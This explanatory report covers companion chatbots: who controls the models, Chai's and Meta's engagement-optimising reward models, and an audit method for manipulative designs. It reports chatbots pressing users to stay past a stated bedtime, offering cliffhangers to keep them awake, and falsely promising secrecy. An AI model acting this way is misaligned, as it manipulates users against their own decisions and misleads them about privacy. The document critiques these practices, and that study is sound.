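# Companion chatbots built on other developers' models: engagement, user wellbeing and safety

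## What companion chatbots are and who controls each part

A companion chatbot is an AI product designed to sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user across many conversations. People use these products for friendship, romance, role-play or comfort, and some return to the same character for months. Character.AI and Chai are two of the larger services, Zeta is a fast-growing South Korean one, and dozens of small sites compete with them, many run by a single developer. The operator is the company or person that makes the product available. Often, a different developer built the language model that produces the replies, and other users wrote most of the characters, so several parties share control over what a user reads.

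Whether a product is a companion chatbot depends on its intended purpose. Many people talk to a general assistant such as ChatGPT for company, and these conversations can look much like those with a companion chatbot, but ChatGPT's maker offers it mainly for answering questions and doing tasks. A therapy app's operator claims that the app relieves a mental-health problem, usually through a set programme of exercises. That claim raises questions about clinical evidence, which companion operators mostly avoid by not making the claim.

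Companion apps and therapy apps can be hard to tell apart in practice. In an early 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, recalled that nobody wanted his first bots, which offered news and recipes. Then his sister wrote a therapist bot, and the next day the app had 20 active users, who spent an average of 20 minutes on it. A therapist character like this has no clinical programme behind it, so it does not make Chai a therapy app, though a user may not care about the difference.

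Some operators reject the label. Karandeep Anand, then chief executive of Character.AI, said in 2025 that his service was primarily for role-play, which he considered fundamentally different from companionship, Futurism reported. The distinction has some merit, since someone writing a pirate story with a chatbot may feel little attachment to the character. But Character.AI also sells extra memory, which lets a character retain more of its past with a user, and a product built that way fits the definition regardless of why any one person uses it.

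### What goes into a reply

These products all depend on a language model, a program that takes in text, computes which word or piece of a word (a "token") is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats until the reply is complete. Training sets the model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers called parameters. The model retains nothing between replies, so the operator's software has to supply all the relevant text each time. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can process at once.

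That text usually starts with the system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally never sees. The character comes next, a written description that instructs the model to speak as a particular persona. When Chai first let users make characters, each consisted of a prompt, a name and an image, and in 2025 Beauchamp still described user-made content as a "thin layer" on top of the company's engine. The recent conversation follows the character. When the conversation no longer fits in the window, the software has to drop or shorten the oldest part, which is why companions forget things.

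The usual remedy is persistent memory, in which the operator stores selected information outside the model and inserts it into the context in later conversations. Character.AI offers extra "memory pins" at $4.99 a month and reserves the complete set of memory features for a higher tier (*introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite*, September 2026). A companion's "memory" of a user is therefore a record that the operator controls, and its size depends partly on what the user pays.

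Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by continuing its training on new examples or ratings. (Post-training is the wider term for all the training that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text.) An operator can rewrite a system prompt and undo the change within minutes, but behavior learned through fine-tuning remains until someone retrains or replaces the model. A character's creator normally works only with the description and cannot change the parameters.

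### One message, from phone to reply

Suppose a user writes "Rough day. Are you still up?" to Captain Marek, a retired sailor whom a stranger invented two years ago. Details vary between services, but the route is roughly this:

1. The app sends the message to the operator's server. The app store supplied the app and may handle the subscription, but the message does not pass through it.
2. The operator's software checks the account and its allowance. (Non-paying Chai users get 70 messages every three hours, according to Chai Research's *Frequently Asked Questions*.) It may also run a filter over the message.
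3. The software assembles the text for the model: system prompt, description of Marek, stored memories, the latest stretch of conversation, and the new message.
4. It selects a model and sends the text to the machines that run it, which often belong to a hosting service. If the operator buys access to the model as a paid service, the text goes to machines under the model supplier's control.
5. The model generates a reply, or several. Chai generates several and uses a reward model, a second model trained to score possible replies, to choose among them. Chai's replies therefore appear all at once and not word by word.
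6. The operator may filter the result. It then stores the reply, displays it, and can record what the user does next: answer, ask for a different version, or leave.

Each new message repeats the process with a slightly longer text. Beauchamp put a typical Chai session at 90 minutes and about 150 messages. Chai Research reports a total of 1.2 trillion tokens a day, on about 5,000 graphics processors, the chips that run the models.

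The table shows what each party can usually do, though the details vary with contracts and product design. The model supplier has three rows because what it can do depends heavily on how it supplies the model.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier, paid service | The text of each request, within the limits of its contract | The model, its filters, its price, the versions on offer | The operator's access |
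| Model supplier, open-weight download | Nothing | Future releases only | Nothing in practice, apart from suing over the licence |
| Model supplier, submission to a platform | A score and whatever feedback the operator shares | Its next submission | Its own further submissions |
| Hosting service | Technically, data on its machines; contracts usually restrict access | Capacity, hardware, price | The operator's computing |
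| Operator | Nearly everything: chats, accounts, payments, behaviour | Model choice, system prompt, memory, filters, prices, ranking of characters | Any character, any account, the whole service |
| Character creator | Usually how popular the character is, not the chats | The character's description | The character, where the platform allows deletion |
| App store | Downloads, payments, ratings | The app's ranking and the rules for listing it | Distribution through the store, but not a website |
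| User | Their own chats and the public part of a character | Their messages, and settings such as memory pins | The session, the subscription, the account |

Users seem to misjudge the operator's ability to read their conversations most of all. Noé Campo, who built a small service called Seewa AI in three weeks, showed reporters for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) that he could open every conversation on it. His site had promised users, "What happens between you and your companion stays between you." The site also advertised encryption, which it did not have. Encrypting messages on their way to the server would have kept outsiders from reading them, but in an ordinary hosted service the operator's own software still needs readable text to build the prompt.

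Hosting services and app stores can affect a product without seeing its conversations. Beauchamp said that when Chai reached about 500,000 daily users in 2024, the Google database service it relied on could not scale any further, and Chai spent at least three painful months moving parts of its system elsewhere. New users who met an outage left. App stores rank apps partly on retention (the share of new users still using the product some days later), spending and star ratings, so outages also reduced the number of new users who joined.

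### Three ways to supply the model

The operator normally controls the character catalogue, the prompt and the chat logs. Services differ much more in who chooses the model and who can inspect its internals.

#### Outside developers submit models: Chaiverse

Chaiverse is Chai's platform for outside developers, who submit language models to compete for Chai's users. Chai downloads each submission, runs it on a processor it controls and routes some conversations to it. Users see two replies from different models and pick the better one. Beauchamp said the company has an accurate ranking after about 5,000 replies. Chai expresses the ranking as Elo scores, which are used in chess to turn a player's wins and losses into a single number. He dismissed the bottom 80% of submissions. Good models can go into a "blend", which might, for example, randomly send half of the requests to a clever model and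 the other half to a funny one.

Chai uses ratings to compare models faster than the standard method, which gives each model to a separate group of users and measures retention after 30 days. Beauchamp said that ratings cut the wait to about three hours and let a team of roughly five researchers evaluate 20 to 50 models a day. Chai also decides which submissions stay in service, since they run on its machines. It gets much of the work cheaply, having paid model creators a little over $100,000 in total, and it found that paying them did not make them submit more often.

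Chai gives up knowledge of how a model came to behave as it does, because an outside developer chose the training data. That developer is also trying to raise a score, which is easy to do in shallow ways. Beauchamp gave the example that he could make any model 20% funnier just by training it to swear. With blending, one conversation may also contain replies from several models, so anyone investigating a bad reply needs a log of which model produced it.

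It is hard to tell how much of Chai runs on outsiders' models. Beauchamp called Chaiverse "kind of like a prototype". Chai Research says in its FAQ that a proprietary model generates all its characters' replies. Elsewhere, the company counts 51,000 distinct models over its history and describes the hundreds it now runs as trained in-house. In-house training may include further training of another developer's model. Since December 2025, Chai's blend has included two models with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. Those figures match Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released for anyone to download. Chai does not name a base model, so the match is suggestive but not proof.

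#### The operator runs other companies' open-weight models: Character.AI

Character.AI, by contrast, started by building its own models. Its founders, the former Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, promised "personalized superintelligence", and investors valued the way users' conversations improved the company's own model. Both men returned to Google in 2024 under a deal that Futurism values at $2.7 billion. That August, the company said it saw "an advantage in making greater use of third-party LLMs alongside our own" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, cited cost, telling the Financial Times that "It got insanely expensive to train frontier models" (quoted in Capital Brief).

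By mid-2025, Character.AI had stopped developing its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, and Anand told Wired that the company relied on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, and on Meta's Llama. In October 2026, the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had entered bankruptcy. Its latest chief executive, Colin Adams, listed "post-training open-weight models rather than developing proprietary foundation models" among its savings in a sworn declaration to the court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes the wording from the news site 404 Media.

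It is less clear which open-weight models it ran in 2026. Users can choose how long and how chatty the replies are by picking a "chat style" such as PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak or DeepSqueak, but the September announcement does not name the base model for any of these styles.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The model's maker cannot withdraw it, change it overnight or read the chats, and the operator can fine-tune it as far as its licence and budget allow. Character.AI did so using feedback from its own users, if Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* summarises the company's August 2025 account correctly. It therefore kept part of its old feedback loop while using a base model built by another developer. Computing costs fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million over the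 first eight months of 2026. The models account for only part of that fall, because Adams also credited cheaper processors, and the company had fewer users by then.

The disadvantages take longer to appear. Character.AI no longer decides what goes into the base model or when a better one is released, and any competitor can download the same model. The company must also provide all the message filtering itself, because no supplier filters the messages as one might with a paid service.

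The operator's freedom also affects users and creators, since the operator can switch the model behind a character that neither of them has altered. Character.AI handled its September change fairly gently. New chats began on PipSqueak 3, existing chats kept their style, and two older styles stayed available in a menu. Landymore (2026), in *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened*, describes the company's cost-cutting more harshly, citing tighter usage limits and cheaper models that 404 Media called "lobotomized".

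#### Users bring their own model: OpenCharacter

Minh Luong, a developer in London, built OpenCharacter to let users connect their chosen models. Some chose open models whose safety training others had removed. Luong told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that these models would "pretty much say anything". He ran the platform alone until he sold it to an undisclosed buyer.

Under this arrangement, the operator may avoid the largest expense in the business if users also pay to run the models they bring. But it can no longer predict much about how its characters will behave. The same description of Captain Marek could produce a mild old man on one user's model and a very different character on another's, so testing a single model would not cover the whole service. The operator also cannot fix problems by fine-tuning, because it does not control the models.

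Someone who runs such a site and holds its chat logs can still filter messages, remove characters and close accounts. Luong read users' chats and found some of them "quite disturbing". OpenCharacter's code is open-source, however, so others can run copies that the original's owner can't control.

### Users, time and money

Almost all usage figures in this market come from people promoting a product or trying to sell a company. The operators themselves reported the figures below.

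| Service | Users | Time spent | Revenue | Whose claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | About 12 million a month | About 120 minutes a day | $5.3 million in August 2026 | Chief executive's sworn declaration, October 2026 |
| Chai | 1.4 million a day (early 2025) | About 90 minutes a session | $70 million a year (2026) | Founder's interview; company website |
| OpenCharacter | 100,000 | About 30 minutes a day; 3–4 hours for the top 1% | No figure | Founder, 2026 |
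| Seewa AI | Nearly 400 | No figure | About $100 a month | Founder, 2026 |

The Character.AI numbers are probably the best of these because Adams gave them under oath, but they still need care. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the declaration also mentions "tens of millions" of users, and that Adams did not specify whether he measured the 12 million users and the 120 minutes before or after the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat. In 2025 the company had claimed 20 million monthly users. According to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, it also claimed that users spent 80 minutes a day on the service, that half of them were women and that most belonged to Generation Z or younger. Taken at face value, the two sets of figures mean that the number of users fell by 40% while total time fell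 by only about a tenth. Lighter users may have left, or the company may have changed how it counts.

Operators care so much about where their models come from because running them is expensive. Character.AI earned $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising in August 2026, or about 44 cents per monthly user. Computing alone cost about 58 cents per user per month over the year to August, and the company was losing $8–9 million a month. Heavy use brings such a business costs as well as revenue, since every extra message costs money to answer and users on free plans bring in only advertising revenue.

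*State of AI Apps 2026* (Ma, 2026), from the app-data firm Sensor Tower, puts companion apps' mobile revenue at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure for the same quarter of 2023. That is about 8% of the mobile revenue of all generative AI apps. Companion apps' revenue rose about 30% from the previous quarter, the fastest growth of any type of generative AI app, and Zeta's revenue grew faster than any other companion app's, according to Digital Today.

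The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, put the revenue of the UK's companion sector at about £1.3 billion in 2024, several times what Sensor Tower's quarterly figure would imply for the entire world. Sensor Tower counts only mobile revenue, and much companion use happens on websites, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of this size. The two organisations must be defining the sector differently. A linked analysis of 110 companion sites is easier to interpret. It found between 46 and 91 million visits a month from the UK, though one devoted user can account for many visits.

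Operators hear from many grateful users. Beauchamp said that users with eating disorders and depression had told Chai the AI helped them. He thought they liked getting an immediate answer at any hour from something that would not judge them. He was also surprised by how many users wanted an argument, and found that characters like one called something like "bully in the playground" were a popular category. On OpenCharacter, Luong said, most chats were romantic or sexual role-play. Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors, cites six studies from 2024 in which companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did, and better than watching YouTube. In a 2025 survey of British 18- to 24-year-olds by the Autonomy Institute, a research organisation, four in five had used an AI companion, and 17% had felt dependent on one.

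## Choosing what the chatbot is trained to maximise

A language model can produce a dozen possible replies from Captain Marek to "Rough day. Are you still up?" in seconds. The operator usually decides what makes one reply better than another and how to turn that judgement into a number that software can increase. This is true even when the operator did not build the model, because it holds the chat logs and controls which replies users see.

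*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest public account of how a companion operator chose what to train its chatbot to maximise. It describes a system that Chai built around GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. Chai has since moved to much larger models, so the paper no longer describes its current product. But the method is simple enough to work through by hand, and newer systems still use most of its parts.

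Chai fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had made the model's replies bland. The researchers assumed that a social chatbot should above all be engaging and entertaining, so they needed a way to measure that.

### Two measures of engagement

Mean conversation length is the average number of user messages in a session. For a collection of sessions D, where |C| is the number of user messages in session C:

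MCL(D) = (sum of |C| over every session in D) ÷ (number of sessions in D)

Sessions of 4, 10 and 40 messages have a mean of 18, mostly because of the longest session. Real data are far more skewed. Of 531,044 conversations on Chai on 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations can change the mean substantially however much data the operator collects, so the researchers decided to count only conversations of up to 100 messages.

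The cut-off made the measure usable, but it means that a conversation that grows from 90 messages to 110 drops out of the calculation and lowers the average. It also excludes very long sessions, the first place one would look for emotional dependence, meaning reliance on the chatbot to the point that its absence causes distress or that it displaces other support.

The other measure is retention. If G is a group of new users and S(k) is the number of them who chat on day k, then:

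R(k) = S(k) ÷ |G|

If 800 of 10,000 new users chat on day 30, R(30) is 8%. Chai's papers report only relative changes, so a 30% improvement would raise retention from 8% to 10.4%, not to 38%.

### Labelling replies automatically

Developers usually teach a model which replies people prefer by paying annotators to rank them. Chai wanted a cheaper method, so it used 50 million partial conversations from its own logs, each ending with a chatbot reply. For each reply, the data included how many user messages followed, whether the user pressed the button for a different version, and any star rating.

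The main label counts a reply as a success if the user sent at least K more messages after it, so the last K replies before the user leaves count as failures. In a conversation with N replies, reply i gets the label 1 if i is at most N − K, and 0 otherwise. (The paper's formula puts one reply in both groups, but the accompanying definition makes the intention clear.) Chai tried K values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found that 2 worked best.

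Suppose the user with the rough day exchanges six messages with Marek, starting a little after midnight. With K = 2, the labels are as follows.

| Marek's reply | User messages still to come | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks what went wrong | 5 | 1 (success) |
| 2. Remembers a captain he couldn't stand | 4 | 1 (success) |
| 3. Asks how the user's manager reacted | 3 | 1 (success) |
| 4. Suggests a first line for an apology email | 2 | 1 (success) |
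| 5. Points out that it's past one and the email can wait | 1 | 0 (failure) |
| 6. Wishes the user good night | 0 | 0 (failure) |

The fifth reply was probably the most useful of the six, but it is labelled a failure because the user took the advice and went to bed. This example is an inference from the labelling rule, and Irvine and colleagues did not report it.

Some errors like this average out over millions of conversations. If a user stops because the bus has arrived, the last two replies get an undeserved 0, but buses arrive about equally often after every kind of reply. The errors don't average out for replies that encourage sleep, because people do leave more often after those replies. With more data, the model would learn that pattern more reliably.

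Chai also tried two other kinds of label. One counted a reply as a success unless the user asked for a different version (a "retry"). The other used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

### The reward model and best-of-N selection

The labels train a reward model, which here was a version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. It reads the end of the conversation and a possible reply, and it outputs the probability that the reply would earn the label 1:

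R(reply) = P(label = 1, given the reply and the conversation so far)

The chatbot can then use "best-of-N" selection, in which GPT-J generates N replies, the reward model scores each one, and the software sends the reply with the highest score. This doesn't change GPT-J's parameters.

Suppose the user now mentions the alarm is set for six, and Chai, using its default of N = 4, generates these candidates. The scores are invented.

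| Candidate reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to get some sleep | 0.41 |
| Sympathises about early starts | 0.62 |
| Asks what the early start is for | 0.74 |
| Offers one last story, about what the crew found in the hold | 0.83 |

The software sends the story, although neither the company's staff nor the stranger who invented Marek wrote an instruction to keep tired people awake. This kind of selection could therefore produce some of the farewell tactics covered in the next section without anyone designing them.

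The labels cause harm only when a reply can change whether the user stays, though, because only the differences between candidates matter. If the user were going to leave whatever Marek replied, all four candidates would score low, and the choice between them would make little difference to when the user went to bed.

### Three training targets and two rankings

Chai compared three reward models with a baseline that had none, giving each a separate group of new users for 30 days. One model predicted whether the user would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without a retry, and the last whether both would happen. Irvine and colleagues reported these changes relative to the baseline:

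| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The two engagement measures, conversation length and retention, rank the targets differently. Predicting continuation gave the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Predicting retries barely lengthened conversations, yet it improved retention about twice as much. The combined target improved retention the most, but its lead over the retry target is close to the size of the error margins and could be due to chance.

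An operator that screens reward models by conversation length may reject one before learning how well it retains users. Chai normally tested a new reward model for about twelve hours, and ran a 30-day retention test only if the model beat the previous best on conversation length. In one of those short tests, a model trained on continuation labels lengthened conversations by 51%, while one trained on the same number of retry labels lengthened them by 21%. Had Chai applied its usual rule, the retry model would not have reached the retention test.

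The paper's abstract also overstates the link between conversation length and retention. It presents an increase of up to 70% in conversation length as translating into a rise of more than 30% in retention. In the test that produced the 30.3% rise, conversations were only 16.8% longer.

A plausible reason the rankings differ is that users who retry are still chatting and dislike one particular reply, whereas people stop chatting for many reasons. A cliffhanger may also lengthen a session without giving the user a reason to come back the next week. The experiment did not test either explanation.

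Chai used two easily counted quantities as proxies. Twelve-hour conversation length stood in for 30-day retention, and retention stood in for whether people found the product worthwhile. Conversation length proved an unreliable proxy for retention in Chai's own data, and the paper did not test whether retention reflected how worthwhile people found the product.

Star ratings were less useful than one might expect, partly because 84% of them were the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. Models trained to predict at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by about 9% and 10% respectively, which suggests that avoiding replies people disliked helped more than favouring those they rated highest.

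### Paying for more candidates, and blending models

Best-of-N selection improves with more candidates, but the operator pays to generate every one. Going from four to eight lengthened conversations by 6.9%, and going to 16 lengthened them by 13.6%, but the cost of generating replies doubled at each step. Slower replies also shortened conversations, by 3.0% when Chai deliberately added one second of delay and by 6.1% when it added two. The company settled on four candidates, though Beauchamp told Latent Space in 2025 that it was by then generating 16.

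Adding training data helped more than enlarging the reward model. Ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with 5 points for ten times as many parameters. An operator with many users can collect those labels at almost no cost, which gives it an advantage that a small competitor cannot download.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, applied a more careful retention method to Chai's practice of answering each message with a model picked at random. They blended three models of 6 to 13 billion parameters and compared the blend with each of its parts and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they put at 175 billion. Each system served its own group of new users for 30 days. The researchers then divided the test group's retention by the control group's:

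q(k) = R_test(k) ÷ R_control(k)

A holiday or a redesign of the app affects both groups, so most of its effect cancels out of the ratio. The researchers also found that retention falls roughly as a power of time, R(k) ≈ R(1) × k^β, where β is negative. Taking logarithms turns the comparison into a straight line:

log q(k) = Δζ + Δβ × log k

Δζ is the test system's advantage on the first day, and Δβ shows whether it then loses users more slowly than the control. Vicuna, one of the three models in the blend, started poorly (Δζ of −0.4, against 0.2 for the blend) but held on to its remaining users better than any of the others (Δβ of 0.9, against 0.5 for the blend). A test lasting a day or two would have ranked it last.

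The blend beat GPT-3.5 on retention and time spent at day 20, using about a twentieth of the computation. The precision of this result is unclear because the text gives at least 10,000 users per group, but a figure caption gives 5,000.

Lu and colleagues conceded that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". Their alternative was the average time each user spent chatting, which also doesn't measure benefit to the user.

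### What Chai and Meta have disclosed since

Reinforcement learning goes further than using a reward model to choose among finished replies (best-of-N selection). It changes the chatbot's parameters so that the chatbot itself produces high-scoring replies. Irvine and colleagues presented best-of-N selection as a first step towards reinforcement learning, which Chai has since used to train its models.

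The aim appears to have changed little. Chai Research's *AI Post Training* announces a tenfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning, using the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro as the base model. The same page introduces a talk by a company researcher on models "optimizing for user retention", and elsewhere Chai Research describes its language models as "optimized for entertainment".

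Chai now talks about other goals too. In a July 2026 press release, *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026), the company promised to protect the "long-term wellbeing" of its customers and the community, but named no measure of wellbeing. In the same release, it described the app as "designed to be the most engaging social AI". In an earlier release (PRUnderground, 2026), Chai described safety as "a performance metric, not a filter" and said it now uses suicide-prevention data in training. That may well improve replies in a crisis, but it would not show whether an ordinary user is better off after six months.

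*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind user-made characters on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, all built on Meta's own Llama 3.1. Meta tested each public release for a week on randomly chosen users. It measured "breadth", the average share of days on which a user engaged, and "depth", the amount of engagement among those who engaged at all. Seven of the eight releases after launch improved on the version before, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

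Meta relied mainly on paid annotators, who read a character's description and the conversation so far, then picked the more engaging of two replies. Its reward model gives each reply a score r and converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Even after training on all data gathered up to December 2024, the model matched annotators' choices in live chats only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even paid annotators seem to find engagingness hard to judge.

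The researchers also trained models to predict whether real users would do things such as send another message within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They decided against using these predictions directly in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could raise the scores without giving better replies. Thumbs-ups, for example, cluster at the end of conversations, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so training on them encourages flattery and gives warm goodbyes too much credit. Chai's continuation label has the opposite problem, because it gives warm goodbyes no credit at all.

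The reward model was a poor proxy for engagement in Meta's twelfth version. On conversations drawn from user traffic, it scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On internal test conversations, the figure was 43.7%. Among real users, engagement breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had also started using far more emojis. Meta then tried to keep the win rate on user traffic below 65%, ideally around 60%, and the next three versions increased engagement again.

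Meta caught the problem because it compared the reward model's scores with real engagement a week later. It had no equivalent check on whether engagement was good for people. Nie and colleagues mention wellbeing as one purpose of the product, but none of the rewards or metrics they list measures it.

### Is engagement evidence of value?

Beauchamp told Latent Space that "you can't cheat consumers." Someone who gets bored with Chai can easily try Character.AI for a day and come back, so he thinks people spend 90 minutes on an app only if it gives them a better experience. Chai Research's *Applied Research* similarly claims that engagement and revenue rise only when the AI improves.

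This argument has some merit. A dull chatbot will lose its users, and it's hard to trick people into coming back for a month when they can easily switch to a free alternative. Adults are also entitled to decide what they enjoy, and an operator that overrides their choices for the sake of their wellbeing should have good evidence for doing so.

But engagement also changes for reasons that have little to do with value. A one-second delay shortened conversations on Chai by 3% with no change in the replies, and Beauchamp himself considered the extra laughs from training a model to swear superficial. Switching between apps shows which chatbot a person prefers, but not whether they are better off than if they had called a friend or gone to sleep.

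Beauchamp's own comparison with TikTok is a bigger problem for his argument. He described swiping through videos, feeling increasingly lazy, then realising he had wasted 40 minutes. He argued that conversation with an AI leaves no such remorse because the user takes part. That may be true, but he also put the average TikTok session at 70 minutes, so he accepts that people can spend a long time on something they regret. Session length therefore cannot distinguish a good product from a bad one. His case depends on how users feel afterwards, which an operator can learn only by asking them.

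Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that companies market companions as a source of meaningful connection while designing some of them to deepen dependence, often at the user's expense. They call this conflict the "engagement–wellbeing paradox". Their argument is theoretical, so it cannot establish how many users end up worse off.

Whatever the developer's motives, one objection to maximising conversation length and retention is that they measure how much a chatbot appeals to people, not whether it does them good. A widow who talks to the chatbot every night for three weeks, then starts seeing her friends again and deletes the app, would count as a lost user on day 30. A man who has begun cancelling plans so he can keep chatting would count as a success, and so would a woman who enjoys an hour of interactive fiction before dinner. Studies of wellbeing are needed to establish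 whether users benefit.

### Training for something else

The most direct alternative is to ask users how they are doing and put the answers into the reward. A reward model could predict a survey score W as well as engagement E, and the operator could train on a weighted sum:

reward = E + λW

The weight λ sets how much engagement the operator will give up for a given improvement in wellbeing. Neither Chai nor Meta has reported trying this, and it would be difficult in practice. Someone who sends 150 messages a session receives 3,000 replies over 20 sessions, and the operator could not tell from a monthly survey which of them helped. People who have left the app may not answer at all. If nearly everyone gives top marks, as with Chai's star ratings, the model also has very little to learn from.

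Surveys are easier to use for comparing whole models than for scoring single replies. An operator could randomly assign users to the old or new model, as Chai did in its retention tests, and ask both groups the same questions after 30 days. It could then set a limit on harm that applies however much engagement improves. Suppose 4% of users on the old model show signs of emotional dependence, and the operator refuses to release any model that raises that above 4.5%. It would reject a new model that raised dependence to 5%, even if retention improved by 20%. If the operator instead combined engagement and harm into one weighted score, the same model could pass, because a large enough gain in engagement can outweigh any harm.

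Such a limit works only if enough people answer. If each group had 10,000 users and everyone responded, the chance error (one standard error) on the difference between 4% and 5% would be about 0.3 percentage points, so the operator would very probably notice the rise. If only 500 in each group responded, the error would be about 1.3 points, larger than the one-point rise. A small operator could easily pass its own test despite a harmful rise because it had too few answers to detect it.

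Meta already uses limits of this kind. A model must pass automated safety checks and adversarial testing for unsafe content before release, however engaging it is. The 65% win-rate rule protects engagement by stopping training from over-optimising against the reward model. The published work from Chai and Meta does not test a limit based on wellbeing or dependence.

An operator could also stop penalising the chatbot for ending conversations well. At a minimum, it could exclude from the training data any reply that comes after the user has signalled a wish to stop. It could go further and count a reply as a success if it helped the user do something they had said they wanted to do, such as sleep or phone a sister. But a chatbot rewarded for endings might hurry people away when they want company, and Meta's experience with thumbs-ups suggests that a user's thanks would be a poor way to recognise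 a good ending.

Nobody at Chai or Meta has reported an experiment with either version, but Chai's 2023 test was similar in one respect, because its retry label does not penalise endings. If Marek says good night and the user goes to bed without asking for another version, the reply counts as a success. The reward model trained on those labels improved 30-day retention by 24.7%, about twice as much as the one trained to keep people talking. Also requiring the conversation to continue increased retention further, but that gain may have been due to chance.

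The retry model may have done well only because it avoided bad replies, and Chai did not ask those users whether they were sleeping better or seeing more of their friends. Still, the result weakens the commercial argument for penalising every goodbye. Any operator that already trains on its own logs could test this directly and cheaply by removing the replies that follow a goodbye, retraining the reward model, and comparing retention and survey answers after 30 days.

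## Checking the interface and pricing for pressure to stay

An operator can train its chatbot carefully and still pressure users to stay through a notification schedule, a pop-up or a price list. Outsiders can inspect these far more easily than a reward model, because most of the work takes only a phone, a payment card and about a week. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, inspected Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi this way in November 2025. One researcher recorded the screen while following a script on each app, from sign-up to cancelling a subscription. Other team members then annotated the recordings. AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the same team, reports a total of 276 "dark patterns", meaning designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended them to.

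The procedure below extends that script with more goodbyes and a longer absence.

| Point | What to try | Acceptable | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | Accept every default; ask who can read the chat | Accurate answers; notifications off until the user wants them | Promises of secrecy or unlimited memory |
| Mid-session | Mention a bedtime; tell the character to stop something | The next reply respects the limit | The reply argues with the limit or starts a quarrel |
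| Goodbye | Say goodbye at least 20 times, across several characters | A farewell that needs no answer | Guilt, a teaser, a refusal |
| Absence | Stay away for 4 hours, 25 hours and a week | Silence, or a message the user asked for | "I miss you" |
| Payment | Use up the free allowance, subscribe, cancel | The price comes before the effort; cancelling is as easy as subscribing | The price comes after the effort, or the character pleads |

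Many designs fall between the last two columns. A reviewer can place them by first identifying what the user has already decided, such as going to bed or not paying. The product can give the user relevant facts, but it shouldn't work against that decision by giving false information, leaving information out, or playing on the user's feelings for the character. A quick check is to rewrite the message as a plain notice from the company. "You have used your ten free messages" is already one. "I miss you" becomes "You haven't opened the app for four days", which the user already knew, so the original added only pressure.

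This test adapts a definition from *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues. They object to designs that exploit people's impulse to look after relationships so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own.

### First use and mid-session

Much of the manipulation at first use consists of claims that an inspector can check individually. Rauh and colleagues found characters with supposedly "infinite" memory, and all five apps had at least one default that worked against the user, such as a public profile or a paid model where a free one was available. Asking the character to keep a secret is another useful test. Meta receives conversations with its chatbots, but when researchers asked one to promise it wouldn't tell, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns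 of AI Chatbots*.

Early affection is harder to judge. Characters in all five apps expressed vulnerability or longing almost from the first message, which may be what a user who has just created a girlfriend character wants. The inspector should also create a character that is only a friend and see whether it expresses the same feelings as early.

During a session, follow-up questions are weak evidence of pressure to stay, because people ask them too. An inspector can learn more by stating a limit and seeing how the companion responds. In material Hiniker and colleagues collected, one user mentioned a nine o'clock curfew, and the companion answered that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. One told his companion he was tired of studying. It replied that it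 wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up asking what was worrying it. The study was small and relied on volunteers from online communities, so it can't show how common such replies are.

### Goodbye

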